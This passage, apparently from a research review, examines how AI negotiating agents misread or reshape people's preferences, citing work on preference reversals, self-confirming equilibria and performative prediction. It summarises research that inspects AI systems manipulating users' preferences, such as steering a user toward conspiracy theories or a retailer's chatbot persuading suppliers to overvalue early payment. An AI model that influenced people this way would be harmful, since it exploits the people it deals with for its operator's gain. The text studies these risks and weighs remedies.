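Projection can also affect which evidence a negotiator collects. In Van Kleef and De Dreu's experiments, selfish negotiators who knew nothing about the other side asked more about its intention to compete, while cooperative ones asked more about its intention to cooperate. An agent that did this would tend to hear more about what it already expected, so its own interests would affect both what it asked and how it interpreted the answers.

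### Preferences that change during the talks

So far, the person has had fixed preferences that the agent might misread. But people often work out what they want while answering. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviewed experiments in which two ways of asking the same question produced opposite answers. In one, gamblers at a Las Vegas casino considered two bets:

- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24
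- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. The gamblers chose them about equally often, but about 88 per cent set a higher selling price on the second. Even among those who had chosen the first bet, 87 per cent did so. Slovic's explanation is that people pay attention to the size of the prize when asked for a price and to the chance of winning when asked to choose.

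The same thing happens with delayed payments, which suppliers often negotiate. When offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74 per cent of participants chose the earlier payment. But when they had to name the smallest immediate sum they would accept in place of each payment, 75 per cent put a higher price on the later one. An agent that offers a supplier two packages could therefore conclude that the supplier cares most about being paid early, while an agent that asks for prices could conclude the opposite, even if the supplier answers both sincerely. Economists mostly failed to eliminate these reversals by raising the stakes, but the reversals disappeared in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Experienced suppliers may therefore be more consistent than the people in these experiments.

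Making offers can change preferences too. In *Dynamic Valuation*, by Curhan, Neale and Ross, participants played students and financial aid officers negotiating a loan. They came to like proposals more after making or accepting them. The officers also came to like proposals less after receiving them from the student, but the students did not react this way to the officers' proposals. In later experiments, choosing an opening offer was enough to make people value it more, and having to justify it increased the effect. An agent that asks "Why is that important to you?" may therefore strengthen that preference.

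Some of these changes may not last. In experiments on other kinds of decisions, preferences shifted towards the option people were choosing and returned to normal within a week, or even within 15 minutes. So an estimate made during the talks might correctly predict which deal a person will accept but not whether they will be happy with it later.

Most of the agents in the earlier experiments bargained with people whose priorities came from a table of points. Those experiments can't show how much an agent changes what people want, because a unit of spices earned 4 points whatever the agent said. An agent is more likely to change the preferences of real suppliers or job applicants. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that with AI assistants, too, a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies, so a repeated choice isn't necessarily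 evidence of an independent preference.

### Why an accepted offer may prove nothing

An agent can keep a wrong model of the person because its offers never test it. Suppose an agent in the spice game wrongly assumes that the person shares its priorities. It sees no worthwhile trade, so it proposes an even split. The person accepts, as the agent expected.

When the person accepts an even split, the agent learns nothing about their priorities, because the split is worth 25 points under all 24 priority orders and acceptance is equally likely under each. The agent keeps its mistaken belief, and the two sides miss the 20 points they could have gained by trading. If the person has a fixed-pie bias, they hold the same mistaken belief and also find nothing to contradict it.

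Game theorists call a similar situation a self-confirming equilibrium (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*). Each player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens but can be wrong about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. The theory concerns beliefs about how others will play and assumes many repeated games, so it fits a company that negotiates with thousands of suppliers better than a single ten-minute conversation.

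Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, give an example in which an international agency requires countries to grant foreign investors monopolies. Occasionally one of two countries refuses, and all the investment goes to the other. The agency concludes that a country without monopolies gets no investment. But if both refused, investors would still come, and each country's total benefit would be 4, compared with an average of 3.3 for a country that grants monopolies under the current policy. The agency's data on refusals come only from cases in which the investor could go elsewhere.

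Fudenberg and Levine point out that people usually discover a wrong belief that leads them to try something new, while a wrong belief that stops them from trying it can last indefinitely. This is an argument for an agent to assume that trades are possible. If it wrongly thinks the person wants spices, it will propose a trade and may learn of its mistake from a refusal, whereas it may never find out if it wrongly thinks that no trade is possible.

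However, a person who really wants iron might still accept the proposed trade, even though it gives them only 15 points, because their fallback gives them 4. If they do refuse, the agent can't be sure whether it has misjudged their priorities or they think the offer is unfair.

An agent can check whether its own strategy has distorted its model of the person by experimenting, for instance by proposing a trade that it expects the person to reject. If a rejection takes only a little time, this is worth doing even when the agent is fairly confident in its model. Learning is of little use in the last minute of a negotiation, but it is more useful if the agent will meet many similar people, because it can apply what it learns to all of them.

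Li and colleagues' agents nearly always reached agreement, so their deals looked successful, but most missed an option that both sides wanted. The researchers warn that users would not detect such losses from the transcript or satisfaction ratings, and recommend comparing each deal with the other possible deals. This comparison is easy in a simulation, but with real suppliers it requires the knowledge of their preferences that the agent lacked.

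### Accurate predictions of behavior the agent caused

Collecting more data can correct the agent's overconfidence without correcting the behavior that caused it. Suppose an agent becomes tougher the more lying it expects, and its toughness leads people to lie more. If it expects a share *q* of people to lie, the actual share is

$$f(q) = 0.1 + 0.75q$$

If an agent treats people fairly whatever it expects, 10 per cent of them lie. If it starts by expecting 10 per cent to lie and adjusts its toughness to match, 17.5 per cent do. It then raises its estimate and becomes tougher, and about 23 per cent lie. The process settles at 40 per cent, where the estimate matches the outcome. The agent then correctly expects 60 per cent of answers to be truthful, but it has made lying four times as common as it would be under fair treatment.

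Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that influence what they predict. They call a model "performatively stable" if it best fits the outcomes that result from acting on it. The 40 per cent estimate in the example is stable in this sense. They work out when repeated retraining leads to such a model and when that model's error is close to the lowest possible.

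A stable model doesn't always perform well. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding a stable model lead to the worst one available. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also called *Performative Prediction*, write that a model can become more accurate either by learning existing patterns better or by steering people towards behavior that it predicts well. A company that checks only whether its agent's predictions come true can't tell which has happened.

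### When changing preferences pays

An agent may also benefit from changing what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* for systems meant to satisfy their users. In their example, an AI can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it changes him, and he rates all later exposure at +100. A system that adds up the ratings he gives at each step will choose to change him if it plans at least three steps ahead, although the original Bob would have wanted it never to start.

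An intermediary whose operator judged it by people's satisfaction would have a similar incentive to persuade them to want whatever was easiest to arrange. An agent negotiating against the person has an even more direct incentive. For example, if a retailer's chatbot can convince a supplier that early payment matters more than it does, the supplier will accept a larger discount in return for it.

Making a system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably prevent this. Carroll and colleagues show that it removes some of the system's reasons to influence people but can create others by leaving long-term harms out of its planning. For example, the system may favor clickbait because it gets attention now, even though it damages trust later.

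Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for such systems, including satisfying people's original preferences, their current ones and those they end up with. Each goal either permits undesirable influence or can make a system too cautious to be useful. The strictest permits a plan only if every version of the person, before or after any change, would consider it at least as good as doing nothing, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

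*Constructive Alignment* (2026) later proposed limiting influence instead of trying to eliminate it. It suggests capping the shift in preferences at each step and in total over time, with both measured against how the person's preferences would have developed under a reference policy. In a negotiation, the obvious way to estimate that baseline is to ask people to rate possible deals beforehand, but this may itself influence them. In the student loan experiment, changes to this kind of rating and to the discussion before the first offers affected how much preferences shifted.

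*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems aligned strongly with people's past preferences will gradually diverge from those people's current preferences. Negotiation Assistant had this problem on a small scale when users' preferences changed during bargaining.

### Remedies and their costs

Several changes to an agent's design could reduce these problems, but each deals with only some of them.

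| Remedy | What it can reduce | Main drawback | What researchers have tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral assumptions | Guesses in the agent's favour | More cautious early offers | Simulations of a method that keeps all possibilities open |
| Varied, neutral questions | Confirmation and effects of wording | More questions to answer | Tests of wording for hidden facts |
| Checks against offers | Lies and misunderstandings | The agent also influences offers | Experiments with people and simulations |
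| Reading the model back | Mistakes the person wants to correct | People may agree too easily | Chatbots that repeat what people have said |
| A separate questioner | Bias from the agent's own stake | Extra cost and a need for confidentiality | One intermediary, without a test of accuracy |

An agent can stay neutral by giving every remaining priority order equal weight instead of choosing the one that suits it best. It will still misjudge individual people, but its mistakes will no longer consistently favour it. Konishi and colleagues' program also keeps several possible orders open, but their simulations don't isolate the effect of doing so. In the original spice game, a neutral agent would probably do worse than the optimistic IAGO agents, because every participant had the order those agents assumed. A fair test would need people with many different priority orders.

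An agent could ask neutrally which of two issues matters more, then later offer a choice between two packages that tests the same comparison. If the answers conflict, the agent should be less confident about that preference, because the person may have misunderstood, lied or not yet decided. The experiments on selling an iPod show that a question's wording affects whether people admit a fault, but not which wording reveals priorities most accurately. Each extra question also takes time and may oblige the agent to reveal something in return.

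Of the remedies, checking a person's statements against their offers has the best evidence, but that evidence is mixed. In the salary study by Johnson and Gratch, it improved the agent's estimates but not joint value overall. An offer can expose a lie if the person won't give up something they claim not to want. But people adjust their offers to the agent's questions, demands and disclosures, so an offer that matches a statement isn't independent proof that both are sincere. An offer made before the agent has said much about the issues would be a better check, although fewer people may be ready to make one that early.

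An agent could check its model with the person by saying, "I think you care most about spices, then gold. Is that right?" Pactum's chatbot repeats what people have said, and when the IAGO agents drop a contradictory statement, they tell the person which one. Neither gives the person a complete estimate of their priorities.

A "yes" is weaker evidence for the agent's model when people agree readily. Suppose the agent is 60 per cent sure of its model and people always confirm a correct one. If they also confirm a wrong one 30 per cent of the time, a "yes" raises the agent's confidence to 83 per cent. If they confirm a wrong one 80 per cent of the time, it raises the agent's confidence only to 65 per cent. Some people will also have a reason not to correct a mistake. For example, someone who doesn't care about iron might let the agent think that giving it up is a sacrifice. Offering two packages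 and asking which one the person prefers would test the model without suggesting the answer.

A separate questioner with no stake in the outcome still has its own assumptions. The closest example is GPT-4.1's private interviews in the domain sale, but Yang and Nyarko couldn't check whether the model had understood what people wanted.

A company could use a simpler version within a single negotiating system. One program would question the person and estimate their priorities without seeing the company's payoffs, and another would use the estimate to make offers. The first program couldn't project the company's payoffs onto the person, but it might waste questions on comparisons that don't affect the deal. Li and colleagues suggest an even simpler change, which they haven't tested: make the model commit to an estimate of its partner's priorities before it sees its own payoff table. Their transcripts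 could be used to compare this order directly with the usual one, although the negotiators' questions would still limit what a model could learn in either order.
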